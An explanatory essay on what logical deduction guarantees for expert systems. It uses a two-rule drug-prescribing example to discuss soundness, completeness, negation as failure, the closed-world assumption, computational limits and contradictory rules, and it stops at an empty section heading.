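# What logical deduction guarantees about the outputs of large expert systems, and what the guarantees are worth in practice

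## What is a logic-based expert system?

An expert system is a computer program that answers questions in a specialised field, such as medicine or equipment repair, by reasoning from stored human knowledge about that field. One of the first, DENDRAL, begun at Stanford University in 1965, helped chemists work out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. A logic-based expert system stores its knowledge as logical statements and reaches its answers by deduction, as a mathematician proves a theorem from axioms.

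Such a program has two main parts, a knowledge base that holds the facts and rules of the field and an inference engine that derives conclusions from them. According to Lucas, in the encyclopedia article *Expert Systems*, the earliest developers wrote knowledge and reasoning methods together in a general programming language, usually LISP, and could hardly adapt their systems when views in the field changed. With a separate knowledge base, a developer can correct a rule without changing the inference engine. One engine can also serve several fields. Removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, left an empty "shell" called EMYCIN, ready for rules on another subject.

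The separation also matters for guarantees, because a logician can prove something about an engine's method once, and the proof then holds for every knowledge base in the same logical language. The proof does not cover what people write in the knowledge base.

### A prescribing system with two rules

A toy system that decides whether a doctor may give a patient a certain drug will serve as the example from here on. It has two rules:

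- Rule 1: a drug is unsafe for a patient who is allergic to its class.
- Rule 2: a drug may be given to a patient if it treats the patient's infection and is not known to be unsafe for that patient.

It also has four facts. Ann has a streptococcal infection. Amoxicillin treats streptococcal infections. Amoxicillin is a penicillin. Ann is allergic to penicillins.

In logical notation, with *p* for any patient, *d* for any drug, *c* for any class of drugs and *i* for any infection, the rules become:

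- Rule 1: AllergicTo(*p*, *c*) ∧ InClass(*d*, *c*) → Unsafe(*d*, *p*)
- Rule 2: HasInfection(*p*, *i*) ∧ Treats(*d*, *i*) ∧ not Unsafe(*d*, *p*) → MayBeGiven(*d*, *p*)

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". The letters stand for any patient and any drug, so two lines cover every case the system will handle.

Rule 1 is a Horn rule, meaning it has the form "if A and B, then C", with any number of conditions and a single positive conclusion. Developers like this form because reasoning with it is fast. Lucas notes that an engine can work out what follows from a set of Horn rules without variables in time proportional to the size of the set. Once a rule may conclude "C or D", the problem becomes NP-complete, so in practice the time needed may grow exponentially with the number of rules. Rule 2 is not strictly a Horn rule, because one of its conditions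 is negative. The engine counts "not known to be unsafe" as satisfied when it fails to derive "unsafe", a convention called negation as failure.

A conclusion follows from a set of statements, which are said to entail it, if it is true in every situation in which they are all true. Amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann in every situation, real or imaginary, in which she is allergic to penicillins, amoxicillin is a penicillin and rule 1 holds, whatever her age or the price of the drug. Those three statements therefore entail that amoxicillin is unsafe for her, and anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of them. Shrobe and Koile (2005), in *Representations for KBS*, a lecture for an MIT course on knowledge-based systems, describe theorems as statements "we're forced to believe if we believe the axioms".

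An inference engine cannot check every possible situation, because there are infinitely many, so it applies a few fixed inference rules to the symbols. One, universal instantiation, lets it replace the letters with particular names, so that rule 1 becomes a statement about Ann, amoxicillin and penicillins. Another, modus ponens, lets it derive Q from P and "if P then Q". The recorded chain of these steps is called a derivation. Because entailment is defined by truth in situations and derivation by operations on symbols, the two don't automatically agree. An engine is sound if everything it derives is also entailed.

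### Forward and backward chaining

An engine can apply the same rules in two directions. In forward chaining it starts from the facts and adds whatever the rules allow, until there is nothing new to add. For Ann the steps are these:

1. The fact that Ann is allergic to penicillins matches the first condition of rule 1, with *p* = Ann and *c* = penicillins.
2. The fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin matches the second condition, with *d* = amoxicillin.
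3. Both conditions hold, so the engine adds "amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann".
4. In rule 2, the facts about Ann's infection and about what amoxicillin treats satisfy the first two conditions. The third condition fails, because the engine has just derived "unsafe". Rule 2 produces nothing.

Backward chaining starts from a question, in this case "may amoxicillin be given to Ann?". The engine looks for a rule with a matching conclusion and finds rule 2, whose conditions become new questions. The first is whether Ann has an infection that amoxicillin treats, and two facts show that she does. The last is whether amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann. Rule 1 has the matching conclusion, and its conditions, the allergy and the drug class, are both among the facts. Amoxicillin is therefore unsafe for Ann, and the last condition of rule 2 fails. No other rule leads to "may be given", so the engine reports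 that it cannot derive that amoxicillin may be given to Ann.

Both routes derive "unsafe" but not "amoxicillin may be given to Ann". Failing to derive a statement is weaker than denying it. The system has not derived that amoxicillin may not be given to Ann, and neither rule would allow it to.

Brachman and Levesque (2005), in the lecture *Rules in Production Systems*, explain that a conditional "if P then Q" can turn an assertion of P into an assertion of Q, or a goal of Q into a goal of P. The choice between reasoning forward from assertions and backward from goals is mostly about efficiency. In *Expert Systems as Deductive Systems*, a 1988 technical report from a Dutch research institute, Eliens rejects the forward construction as inefficient because a user seldom wants everything that the knowledge base implies. For example, a doctor who asks about one drug doesn't need a hospital system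 with thousands of drugs on file to list every drug that is unsafe for each patient.

Lucas gives the general pattern in one line. If KB is the knowledge base of rules and F the set of facts observed in a particular case, then S is a deductive solution when

KB ∪ F ⊨ S, and KB ∪ F contains no contradiction.

The sign ∪ joins the two sets, and ⊨ stands for "entails". Expert systems can also reason in other ways, such as abductive diagnosis, in which the program looks for a hypothesis that entails the observations, such as a disease that would explain the symptoms. The disease is only a candidate explanation, because the observed symptoms do not entail it. The guarantees discussed here concern conclusions that follow from the knowledge base and the facts.

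### Rules as instructions, and rules with confidence numbers

Many programs called expert systems contain "if ... then" rules but are not logic-based in this sense. A large group of them are production systems. Davis and King's *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* traces the idea to the logician Emil Post in 1943 and describes three components: a set of rules, a database (often called the working memory) that reflects the current state of affairs, and an interpreter that repeatedly selects an applicable rule and executes it. The "then" part of a production rule is an action. According to W3C's *RIF Production Rule Dialect* (2012), a proposed web standard for exchanging such rules between programs, the action may assert, modify or retract a fact, or have some other effect, such as printing a message. When several rules apply at once, a conflict resolution strategy picks the one to run.

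The order in which rules run can change the outcome, even when the rules and starting facts are the same. In a shop example from W3C, one rule promotes a "Silver" customer with a cart worth at least $2,000 to "Gold", and another gives Silver and Gold customers 5% off the cart. If the promotion runs first, a Silver customer with a $2,000 cart becomes Gold and then gets the discount. If the discount runs first, her cart drops to $1,900 and she stays Silver.

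The prescribing system has the same weakness if a programmer writes it as production rules. At the start, the working memory holds only the four facts about Ann and amoxicillin. It does not yet contain "unsafe", so rules 1 and 2 both apply. If the engine's strategy selects rule 2 first, the engine records that amoxicillin may be given, then runs rule 1 and records that it is unsafe. Both entries stay in memory unless another rule removes one. In the forward derivation above, the engine avoided this only because it finished with rule 1 before it tested the negative condition of rule 2.

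Deletion can do worse than make the order matter. Eliens constructs a case with three rules that have no stable meaning at all. Call the possible entries A, B and C:

- If A is present, delete B and add C.
- If B is present, delete C and add A.
- If C is present, delete A and add B.

Suppose the memory starts with A alone and the system runs one rule at a time, skipping any rule that would change nothing. The memory goes from A to A and C, then to B and C, then to A and B, then back to A and C, and the cycle repeats forever. The system never reaches a final set of facts that could be called the consequences of the rules.

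The problem disappears if the rules can only test whether an entry is present and add new entries. Eliens shows that such rules correspond closely to Horn rules, and that if the number of possible facts is finite, applying the rules repeatedly always produces a single set of conclusions in finitely many steps. A logical rule therefore differs from a production rule in what it is allowed to do, and the "if ... then" wording doesn't show which kind a rule is. This has some practical importance because rules in the core language that W3C defines for exchanging rules can be read either as logical statements or as actions that only assert facts.

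Several researchers have tried to recover the guarantees for full production systems by translating them into logic, and have succeeded for restricted classes. *Programming in logic without logic programming* (2016) reviews attempts from the 1990s onwards, most of which map production rules into logic programs, and finds that none of those mappings overwrites its data as production systems do. It proposes instead to treat production rules as a separate kind of logical statement, called a reactive rule.

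Confidence numbers also take a system outside ordinary logic. MYCIN's database attached to each fact a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which recorded how strongly the evidence confirmed or disconfirmed it. Davis and King give the examples of 0.8 for a certain organism being *E. coli* and −1.0 for its being sensitive to penicillin. If Ann's record gave her allergy a confidence of 0.6, Rule 1 as it stands would not determine what follows. Someone would have to decide how 0.6 combines with the other conditions and how high the result must be before the system withholds the drug. Entailment settles neither question because it deals only in true and false. Lucas regards the early numerical additions to rules as outdated and notes that methods based on probability theory have replaced them. Those methods have their own theorems, which are about probabilities.

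Soundness is a relation between statements that are true or false in a given situation. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" is such a statement. An instruction such as "Change the customer's status to Gold" is neither true nor false, and neither is "*E. coli*, 0.8" until someone supplies a theory of what the number means. Theorems about logical deduction therefore apply directly only to systems whose rules are logical statements. For other systems, a developer must first find a faithful translation into such statements or else prove something different, for example about the sequence of states that the program passes through. The theorems do not apply directly to MYCIN, the best-known early expert system, because it used certainty factors and because its rules, as Eliens points out, contained explicit instructions to test conditions and perform actions.

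### The case for logic engineering

In the 1980s and 1990s, a group of researchers, many of them working on medical systems, argued that developers should build expert systems on logic from the start. They called this approach logic engineering. The name came from the Computational Logic Group at Imperial College in London, and a laboratory at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund popularized it. In *Logic engineering in medicine*, Lucas (1995) surveyed the field and set out the argument that medicine is safety-critical, so its software needs engineering principles with a solid foundation, and that logic has such a foundation.

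Lucas lists several advantages of logic. Logical statements have exact meanings, so developers and doctors have to decide what they mean by a rule when they write it down. The theorems about deduction are proved before any rules are written, so a doctor can trust that every derived conclusion follows from the represented knowledge, and a complete method finds every relevant conclusion. There are also established methods for finding conflicts among the data and rules. For example, the knowledge base of OaSiS, a cancer-treatment system, included a logical constraint against adding an avoidable action to a treatment plan if the action would aggravate a hazardous side effect of something already in the plan. This constraint is similar to rule 1 but more elaborate, and a doctor can read and dispute it.

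Lucas thought the usual complaint that logic is too weak or too slow for real problems applied less to medicine. Mathematicians need very expressive logics, but much medical knowledge consists of a huge number of particular facts, which ordinary first-order logic (the kind used for rule 1) can express. He acknowledged, however, that developers used logic only on a small scale for practical medical systems, that most of the work was still in the laboratory, and that there was no generally accepted method for building such a system. So the case for logic in medicine rested mainly on what the theorems imply and on a few promising prototypes, with little clinical experience to support it.

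In their lecture, Shrobe and Koile introduce logic as a formal inference system that "preserves truth" but is "Not a guarantee of correct answers". They also describe a "received mindset", in which logic means being correct and error-free at the first attempt, and recommend a more exploratory attitude. Logic suits a task, they say, when its policies are in principle complete and consistent. That condition is hard for a company's rulebook to meet, and it looks harder still for clinical medicine.

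The theorems themselves are not in dispute. Lucas grants that they don't guarantee medically sound content, and he calls separate validation, the checking of answers against the real task, indispensable. It is still an open question how much the logical foundation is worth once a system is large. If Ann's allergy is missing from the prescribing system's facts, the same two rules derive that she may be given amoxicillin. Every step of that derivation is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because Ann is still allergic. Whether logic makes a large expert system dependable therefore depends on how many of its failures come from the reasoning rather than from the facts and rules that people put into it.

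## What exactly does logical deduction guarantee?

Logicians write KB ⊢ A when an inference engine can derive the statement A from the knowledge base KB, and KB ⊨ A when KB entails A. In this notation, soundness is the claim that, for every KB and every A,

if KB ⊢ A, then KB ⊨ A.

A proof of soundness lets a user run a finite computation and learn something about every situation in which KB is true, even if there are infinitely many. The proof for Horn rules is short and shows exactly what the guarantee depends on.

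### The proof for Horn rules

A derivation is a finite list of statements. Each line is either a fact from KB or the conclusion of a rule in KB, with names in place of the rule's letters, whose conditions all stand on earlier lines. The derivation that amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann has three lines:

1. Ann is allergic to penicillins (a fact).
2. Amoxicillin is a penicillin (a fact).
3. Amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann (rule 1, applied to lines 1 and 2).

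Let M be any situation in which every fact and rule of KB is true. We prove that every line of every derivation is true in M by induction on the length of the derivation. This means going through the lines in order and, at each one, using the truth of the lines before it.

- Line 1 has no earlier lines to rest on, so it is a fact from KB and is true in M.
- For any later line, suppose that all the lines before it are true in M. If the new line is a fact, it is true in M as well. If it comes from a rule, the conditions stand on earlier lines, so they are true in M. The rule is true in M for all patients, drugs and classes, including the ones named here. When an "if ... then" statement is true and its conditions are true, its conclusion is true too.

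So the last line, A, is true in M. We assumed only that KB is true in M, so A is true in every situation where KB is true, which is what KB ⊨ A means.

This argument applies to derivations of any length, so if the premises are true, a conclusion that takes 10,000 steps is as secure as one that takes a single step. The argument also relies only on the facts and rules in the derivation, so a false statement about heart drugs elsewhere in the knowledge base cannot make line 3 false.

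However, the guarantee covers only situations in which all the premises are true. If they are true, amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann. If a clerk entered another patient's allergy under her name, the derivation is still correct, but its conclusion may be false. If the premises contradict one another, they can never all be true, so they entail every statement and the guarantee never applies.

A set of inference rules can easily be unsound. In the MIT lecture *Representations for KBS*, Shrobe presents a "bogus proof" and asks students to find the mistake. A medical version starts from the premise that every patient is allergic to something. An arbitrary patient, Bea, is therefore allergic to some thing, *s*. Bea could have been any patient, so the proof concludes that every patient is allergic to *s*. This last step is wrong because *s* stood for whatever Bea is allergic to, and another patient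 may be allergic to something else. The rules in the lecture forbid generalising from a statement that contains a name introduced in this way. An engine without that restriction would derive false conclusions from true premises, through steps that look much like legitimate ones.

### Checking a derivation

Finding a derivation may take a long search, but checking one doesn't. For each line, the checker looks up the fact or rule cited, substitutes the names for any variables, and confirms that any conditions of the rule appear on earlier lines. A doctor could check Ann's three lines this way by hand. A program that only checks derivations can be far smaller than an inference engine, and a separate team can write it. If the checker is correct, its users don't have to trust the engine, because any invalid step the engine produces will fail the check.

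When rules only add facts, every conclusion has a derivation that can be checked. Eliens represents a derivation as a tree, with the conclusion at the root, the initial facts at the tips, and each statement in between following by some rule from the statements directly above it. He proves that the facts an engine can derive by applying the rules repeatedly are exactly the roots of such trees. He also notes that any statement with a tree has one in which no statement occurs twice on any path from root to tip. An engine can therefore abandon circular lines of reasoning without losing any conclusions.

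Some current systems give the user the derivation as the explanation of an answer. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes s(CASP), a reasoner that works backward from a question. When it succeeds, it justifies the answer with a trace of the successful derivation, which it can also present in ordinary English. When it fails, it gives a trace for the negated question, so the user can see why the answer was no. One application advises physicians on chronic heart failure. The paper argues for s(CASP), and Arias, a co-author, led the system's development, so the paper is better evidence of what the software produces than of how much doctors gain from it.

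A checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to judge whether the premises are true. The derivation helps with that too, because it lists them. A doctor who knows that Ann's allergy test was repeated last month with a negative result can go straight to line 1. In a knowledge base of 50,000 statements, a reviewer would have to check perhaps a dozen for one answer instead of all 50,000, though the list helps only if someone reads it.

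### Completeness and the least model

Completeness is soundness in the other direction:

if KB ⊨ A, then KB ⊢ A.

A complete engine derives everything that the knowledge base entails. Completeness matters for safety as much as soundness does. A sound engine that never derived anything would make no false statements, but it would also never warn that amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann.

Forward chaining with Horn rules is complete for questions about single facts, and the reason is easiest to see in an example. Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, in *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, describe a steam engine with three warning signals. The system has six rules:

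- Signal 1 means that a valve is closed.
- Signal 2 means that there is a loss of pressure.
- Signal 3 means that the engine is overheating.
- A closed valve together with a loss of pressure means that there is a leak.
- If there is a leak, the engine must be shut down.
- If the engine is overheating, it must be shut down.

If signals 1 and 2 are on, forward chaining starts with these two facts. In the next round it adds the closed valve and the loss of pressure, then the leak, and then the shutdown. The engine has then reached a fixed point, a set of facts to which the rules add nothing new.

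The final set, L, describes a situation in which the statements in L are true and all other simple statements are false. Every fact in KB is true in this situation, because the engine started with the facts. Every rule is true as well, because if a rule's conditions were all in L, the engine would have added its conclusion. All of KB is therefore true in this situation, which makes it what logicians call a model of KB. If KB entails a simple statement A, then A is true in every model of KB, including this one. The only simple statements true in this model are those the engine derived, so the engine must have derived A.

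By soundness, everything in L is also true in every other model. L is therefore the smallest model, called the least model, and contains exactly what the knowledge base forces to be true. For rule 1 and the four facts about Ann, L consists of those facts and "amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann". Dantsin and colleagues credit this result to van Emden and Kowalski, who published it in 1976. The result gives a set of Horn rules one definite meaning, which a programmer can state without describing how any particular engine works.

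"Complete" here means complete with respect to the knowledge base, so a complete engine will derive nothing about kidney disease if nobody has entered a rule about it. Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems seem to conflict because they apply the word to different things. His completeness theorem of 1930 showed that first-order logic has a complete set of inference rules. His incompleteness theorem showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program could list leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. This is because the axioms entail neither those statements nor their negations; the inference rules still derive everything that the axioms do entail.

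Real engines are often incomplete. In *Consistency of Rule-based Expert Systems*, a 1987 Dutch research report, Bezem examines HEPAR, a system with over 400 rules for diagnosing liver and biliary disease, and calls its inference engine "sound, but incomplete". Eliens could prove his model of a MYCIN-style engine complete only when no attribute depends on itself, directly or through other rules. A rule that derived one allergy from another would break that condition. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, can also miss answers that its rules entail. Dantsin and colleagues point out that its search is sensitive to the order in which the programmer writes the rules, although the order doesn't affect what the rules entail. Prolog follows one rule as far as it leads before trying the next, so a badly placed rule that refers back to itself can make it loop forever and never reach a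 later rule that would have given the answer.

### Negation as failure

Horn rules alone can never establish that something is false, as *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, states. Imagine a situation in which every simple statement is true: every patient has every allergy, every drug is unsafe for everyone, and so on. Every Horn rule is true in this situation because its conclusion is true. A set of Horn rules therefore has at least one model in which amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann, so it cannot entail that amoxicillin isn't unsafe for her.

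Rule 2 of the prescribing system has a negative condition, which the engine checks using negation as failure. If we delete the fact that Ann is allergic to penicillins and ask again whether she may have amoxicillin, the engine finds rule 2 and confirms that amoxicillin treats her infection. It then tries to derive that amoxicillin is unsafe for her. Only rule 1 has that conclusion, and it requires an allergy to a class that contains amoxicillin, which no remaining fact records. Because the derivation fails, the engine counts "not unsafe" as satisfied and derives that Ann may be given amoxicillin.

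The soundness proof does not cover this derivation. Suppose Ann has an unrecorded allergy, amoxicillin is unsafe for her, and it may not be given. The three remaining facts are then true, and so are both rules if "not" in rule 2 has its ordinary meaning. But the conclusion is false, so the knowledge base does not entail it.

An extra assumption fills the gap. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two ways of answering questions from stored facts. Under the open-world assumption, which is usual in logic, the engine gives only the answers it can prove. Under the closed-world assumption, the system takes a simple positive statement to be false if there is no proof of it. In Ann's case, this amounts to adding the unwritten premise "amoxicillin is not unsafe for Ann". Rule 2 then applies in the ordinary way, and the conclusion follows. The revised guarantee is that the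 answer is true if the knowledge base is true and the system can derive every case in which a drug is unsafe for a patient.

Whether this second condition holds depends on how people collect the data. A pharmacy's stock list may well satisfy it, because staff enter every delivery and a drug missing from the list is probably missing from the shelf. In the steam engine example, the system concludes from the absence of signal 3 that the engine isn't overheating, which is reasonable as long as the gauge works. Allergy records are less likely to satisfy the condition, because a blank entry may mean that the patient has no allergies, that she has never taken the drug, or that nobody asked.

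A developer who doesn't want to make the assumption can require positive evidence. Tudor and colleagues describe two kinds of negation in s(CASP). Default negation succeeds when the system has no evidence for a statement, while classical negation requires evidence that the statement is false, such as a rule that penguins don't fly. Rule 2 could use classical negation, with a further rule that a drug counts as not unsafe if staff have recorded that the patient has no allergy to its class. If Ann's record is blank, the system will then derive neither "unsafe" nor "not unsafe", so it won't derive that she may have amoxicillin. Someone has to enter the absence of an allergy for each patient and each relevant class, and many questions will go unanswered until they do. I still expect most hospitals to prefer this to a default of "safe".

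#### Conclusions that new facts can withdraw

Ordinary entailment is monotonic, which means that if KB entails A, then KB plus any further statements also entails A. This holds because KB is true in every situation where the larger set is true. Krötzsch (2015), in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*, likewise states that adding facts never removes a conclusion from a knowledge base in Datalog, the language of Horn rules that use only a finite list of names.

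This is no longer true with negation as failure. If someone puts Ann's allergy back into the records, the system can derive "unsafe" again, rule 2 fails, and "amoxicillin may be given to Ann" disappears from the conclusions, although nobody deleted or corrected anything. People often want this, since a doctor would also change her mind on learning of the allergy. But it means an answer holds only for the knowledge base as it was when the engine gave the answer. If a hospital prints the system's recommendation on Monday and a nurse records the allergy on Tuesday, the printed derivation no longer supports its conclusion, even though every premise it lists is still in the knowledge base.

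The checker can confirm a positive line by looking at a few earlier lines, but to confirm "not unsafe, because no derivation exists", it has to establish that nothing in the knowledge base leads to "unsafe". The trace s(CASP) gives for a negated question helps with this because it shows each way the statement might have been derived and where that derivation failed.

Negation can also leave a set of rules without a single meaning. Suppose that one rule prescribes drug A if the system does not derive drug B, and another prescribes drug B if it does not derive drug A. Prescribing either drug alone satisfies both rules. Tudor and colleagues give the abstract version of this pair, which has two "stable models", whereas Horn rules would have one least model. The prescribing system avoids the problem because "unsafe" does not depend on "may be given", so the engine can work out everything that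 is unsafe before it applies rule 2. Rules that can be ordered in this way are called stratified.

The closed-world assumption can create a contradiction if the knowledge base contains "either ... or" statements. Suppose the record shows that Ann is allergic to penicillins or to sulfonamides, but not which. The engine can derive neither allergy, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record. This cannot happen with Horn rules, because their least model satisfies all the rules and every negative statement the assumption adds.

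### Whether the engine finishes

Soundness and completeness don't limit how long it takes to find a derivation, and in full first-order logic an unsuccessful search may never end. Shrobe describes the British Museum algorithm, which generates all possible proofs in order of length and stops when one ends in the desired statement. If KB entails the statement, a proof exists and the algorithm will eventually find it. If KB does not entail it, the algorithm may run forever, and the user can't tell at any point whether a proof is still to come. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no method can avoid this problem in all cases. First-order logic is therefore called semi-decidable, because a program can eventually confirm any entailment that holds but cannot always confirm that a statement is not entailed.

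Horn rules have the same problem if they may contain functions, which build names for new things from existing names. Given a rule that every dose is followed by a next dose, an engine can derive a second dose from the first, then a third, and so on without end, so forward chaining never reaches a fixed point. Dantsin and colleagues show that the difficulty is fundamental, because a few Horn rules with a "next number" function are enough to define addition and multiplication. A program that could always decide what such rules entail could also decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can do that.

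Datalog excludes functions, so there are only finitely many statements to derive and forward chaining always ends. Bezem proves a broader result for expert systems in which every object has exactly one name and the list of names is finite. For these, a program can decide any question by checking every possible situation. He adds that such procedures are of theoretical use only. Even a small system can have too many situations to check. With ten patients and ten drugs, there are 100 statements of the form "drug *d* is unsafe for patient *p*". Each may be true or false, which gives 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. A program that checked a billion of them per second would need around 40 trillion years.

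#### Counting rule instances

Horn rules without variables, such as those of the steam engine, take little computation to reason with, as Lucas noted. A rule with variables is shorthand for many such rules, one for each way of replacing its variables with names. According to Krötzsch, a rule with *m* distinct variables over *N* names has *N*^*m* instances.

Rule 1 has three variables, for the patient, the drug and the class. In a hospital system with 10,000 names in total, it has

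10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^12

possible instances. At a million instances per second, an engine would take about eleven and a half days to go through them. If the number of names doubled, the count would rise by a factor of eight. If someone added a fourth variable to the rule, such as the ward, the count would rise by a factor of 10,000, and the same engine would need more than 300 years.

This difference explains why researchers measure Datalog's running time in two ways. If the rules stay fixed and only the facts grow, the time grows polynomially, as in the factor of eight. If the rules may grow too, the worst case is exponential, and no method can reduce it to polynomial time. The proof uses very unusual rules, though. It encodes an exponentially long computation in statements with long lists of arguments, and Krötzsch notes that it depends on these lists having no length limit. The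 statements in the prescribing system have two arguments each.

Practical engines also avoid most of the 10^12 instances. Nearly all of these instances concern combinations that no fact supports, such as a patient, a drug and another patient in place of the drug class. An engine that starts from the recorded allergies skips them. If 5,000 patients have two recorded allergies each, and each allergy covers a class of 50 drugs, the engine applies rule 1 half a million times. When a doctor asks about one drug for one patient, backward chaining does much less work. Some programs do write out every instance in advance, and Tudor and colleagues say that this is why the standard systems for answer set programming, a form of logic programming with negation, are less suited to large knowledge bases than to combinatorial puzzles.

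#### From Horn rules to ontologies

Many large knowledge bases use description logics, languages for defining categories and their relations. The main reasoning task is subsumption, which means deciding whether everything in one category must belong to another, for instance whether every case of penicillin allergy is a case of drug allergy. The time this takes varies greatly between description logics. EL builds definitions from little more than "and" and "some", and a program can answer its subsumption questions in polynomial time. OWL 2 DL, a web standard for ontologies, adds "or", "not", counting and much else. Subsumption is still decidable in OWL 2 DL, but the worst-case time is doubly exponential even for an idealised computer that always guesses right.

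| Language | What it allows | Does a complete search always end? | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn rules without variables | Rules about particular named things | Yes | Proportional to the size of the rules |
| Datalog | Horn rules with variables and a finite list of names | Yes | Polynomial as facts grow, exponential as rules grow |
| EL | Categories defined with "and" and "some" | Yes | Polynomial |
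| OWL 2 DL | Also "or", "not" and counting | Yes | Doubly exponential, even with perfect guessing |
| Horn rules with functions | Names for endlessly many new things | No | No limit |
| First-order logic | Any combination of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some" | No | No limit |

These are worst cases, and an ontology written for practical use may be much easier than the worst one the language permits. But a developer can't tell from the theorems in advance how hard a particular ontology will be.

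### Expressive power against speed

The pattern in the table reflects a general trade-off. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argued that the difficulty of reasoning correctly in a language "increases dramatically as the expressive power of the language increases". They used this to explain the differences between the knowledge representation systems of their time.

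Much of the computation in deduction comes from incomplete knowledge. Ann, for example, is recorded as allergic to penicillins or to sulfonamides. A tablet that contains one drug from each class is unsafe for her whichever allergy she has, and a doctor would see this at once. To derive it, an engine must consider two cases and find that the conclusion holds in both. Two such statements give four cases, and *n* give 2^*n*. In *KR & R*, a set of lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) describe a puzzle in which each statement offers a choice between two equations, so 30 statements give about a billion systems of equations to solve. They conclude that languages with efficient reasoning leave out this kind of knowledge. A Horn rule has a single conclusion, which can't be "penicillins or sulfonamides", so the engine never has to split a case, but it also never derives that the tablet is unsafe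 for Ann.

It is hard to tell by inspection whether inference in a description language will be tractable. *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) found that the difficulty of inference was "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language. KANDOR's experienced designers conjectured that its algorithm was both complete and fast, but Nebel proved that complete inference was intractable for KANDOR and for another system, BACK. He also argued, using the earlier result, that the same holds for any system of this type with a non-trivial description language. That last claim needs qualifying, because EL keeps inference tractable by leaving out constructs that the 1980s systems included, and people have still built large medical terminologies in it.

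A developer can respond to the trade-off in two ways. One is to restrict the language, as Datalog and EL do, and keep an engine that is sound, complete and reasonably fast. Critics have objected that restricted languages are often too weak for practical applications, because the knowledge that doesn't fit usually ends up in ordinary program code or the user's head. Shrobe, however, says that weaker logics seem to be strong enough to be useful in practice. The other response is to keep a rich language and accept an engine that misses some conclusions, as the developers of Cyc, a very large store of everyday knowledge, eventually did. Both approaches preserve soundness, at least in principle. For a system that issues warnings, I think the restricted language is usually the better choice, because a reviewer can find a missing rule by reading the rules, whereas the engine leaves no record of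 a conclusion it missed.

### What "no answer" means

Suppose a doctor asks whether amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann, and the system doesn't derive that it is. What the doctor can infer depends on how the search ended.

- If a complete engine finished its search, the knowledge base does not entail that amoxicillin is unsafe. It may be unsafe all the same. Only under the closed-world assumption does the failure count as evidence that it isn't.
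- If an incomplete engine finished its search, the knowledge base may or may not entail that amoxicillin is unsafe. All she has learned is that this engine's methods didn't get there.
- If the engine ran out of time or memory, she has learned nothing about entailment either. The derivation might have been one step away, or there might be none.

When the language has classical negation, she can also ask whether amoxicillin is definitely not unsafe. If a complete engine finishes both searches and derives neither statement, the knowledge base doesn't contain enough information to decide. She then knows that she needs more facts about Ann and that more computing time won't help.

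The distinction between these endings matters for safety when an engine uses negation as failure. *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming*, by Apt and van Emden, gives an exact account of finite failure, in which the search ends without success. A timeout isn't a failure in this sense. If a programmer writes the engine so that a search for "unsafe" returns "no" after two seconds, a slow computer or an unusually long allergy list can lead it to derive that a drug may be given. That conclusion is unjustified even though the rules are the same, the facts are complete, and the closed-world assumption therefore holds. The engine avoids this error if it returns "unknown" after two seconds and doesn't let rule 2 treat "unknown" as "not unsafe".

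In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) study programs that answer arithmetical problems in any of many equivalent wordings. They prove that for some collections of problems, a program that accepts every wording and always answers must be wrong infinitely often, whatever its speed and memory. To never be wrong, such a program must be able to say "I don't know". They also show that a useful program of this kind exists. The user sets a time limit in minutes, and within it the program either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or gives up. If a problem in the collection has only one correct answer, the program will give it when the limit is long enough. The preprint is about artificial intelligence in general and doesn't discuss expert systems, but a sound and complete first-order engine with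 a time limit behaves similarly. It can confirm anything the knowledge base entails if the user waits long enough, but when it stops early, the only honest output is "I don't know".

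## What happens when the rules conflict, and can the errors be found automatically?

Suppose a hospital's knowledge base contains "Ann is allergic to penicillins", from her family doctor's letter, and "Ann is not allergic to penicillins", from a skin test. In classical logic, these two facts let an engine derive any statement at all, for instance that another patient, Bea, has malaria:

1. Ann is allergic to penicillins (a fact).
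2. Ann is not allergic to penicillins (a fact).
3. Ann is allergic to penicillins or Bea has malaria (from line 1, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true).
4. Bea has malaria (from lines 2 and 3, because if "A or B" is true and A is false, then B is true).

Logicians call this the principle of explosion. The same four lines work with any other statement in place of "Bea has malaria", including "Bea does not have malaria", so a doctor can't learn anything about Bea from line 4. Every step preserves truth, so the method is still sound, but it guarantees a true conclusion only when all the premises are true, and lines 1 and 2 can't both be true.

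Many expert systems don't explode because their engines can't take steps 3 and 4. An engine that only chains rules never introduces an "or". It treats "allergic" and "not allergic" as two unrelated entries and derives nothing about Bea. Such an engine is incomplete for classical logic, which limits the damage in this case.

It doesn't help Ann, though. Suppose one rule derives "unsafe" from a penicillin allergy and another derives "not unsafe" from the absence of one. If a doctor asks a backward-chaining engine whether amoxicillin is not unsafe for Ann, it returns yes, with a correct derivation from the skin test. It would also return yes if asked whether amoxicillin is unsafe for her, but the doctor has no reason to ask that.

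In a production system, the conflict may leave no record in working memory. *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* (Zhang and Luqi, 1999) describes systems in which a rule with a negative conclusion removes the matching positive fact from working memory. If one rule adds "unsafe" and another deletes it, the memory never holds a contradiction, and Ann's treatment depends on which rule ran last.

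### Where contradictions come from

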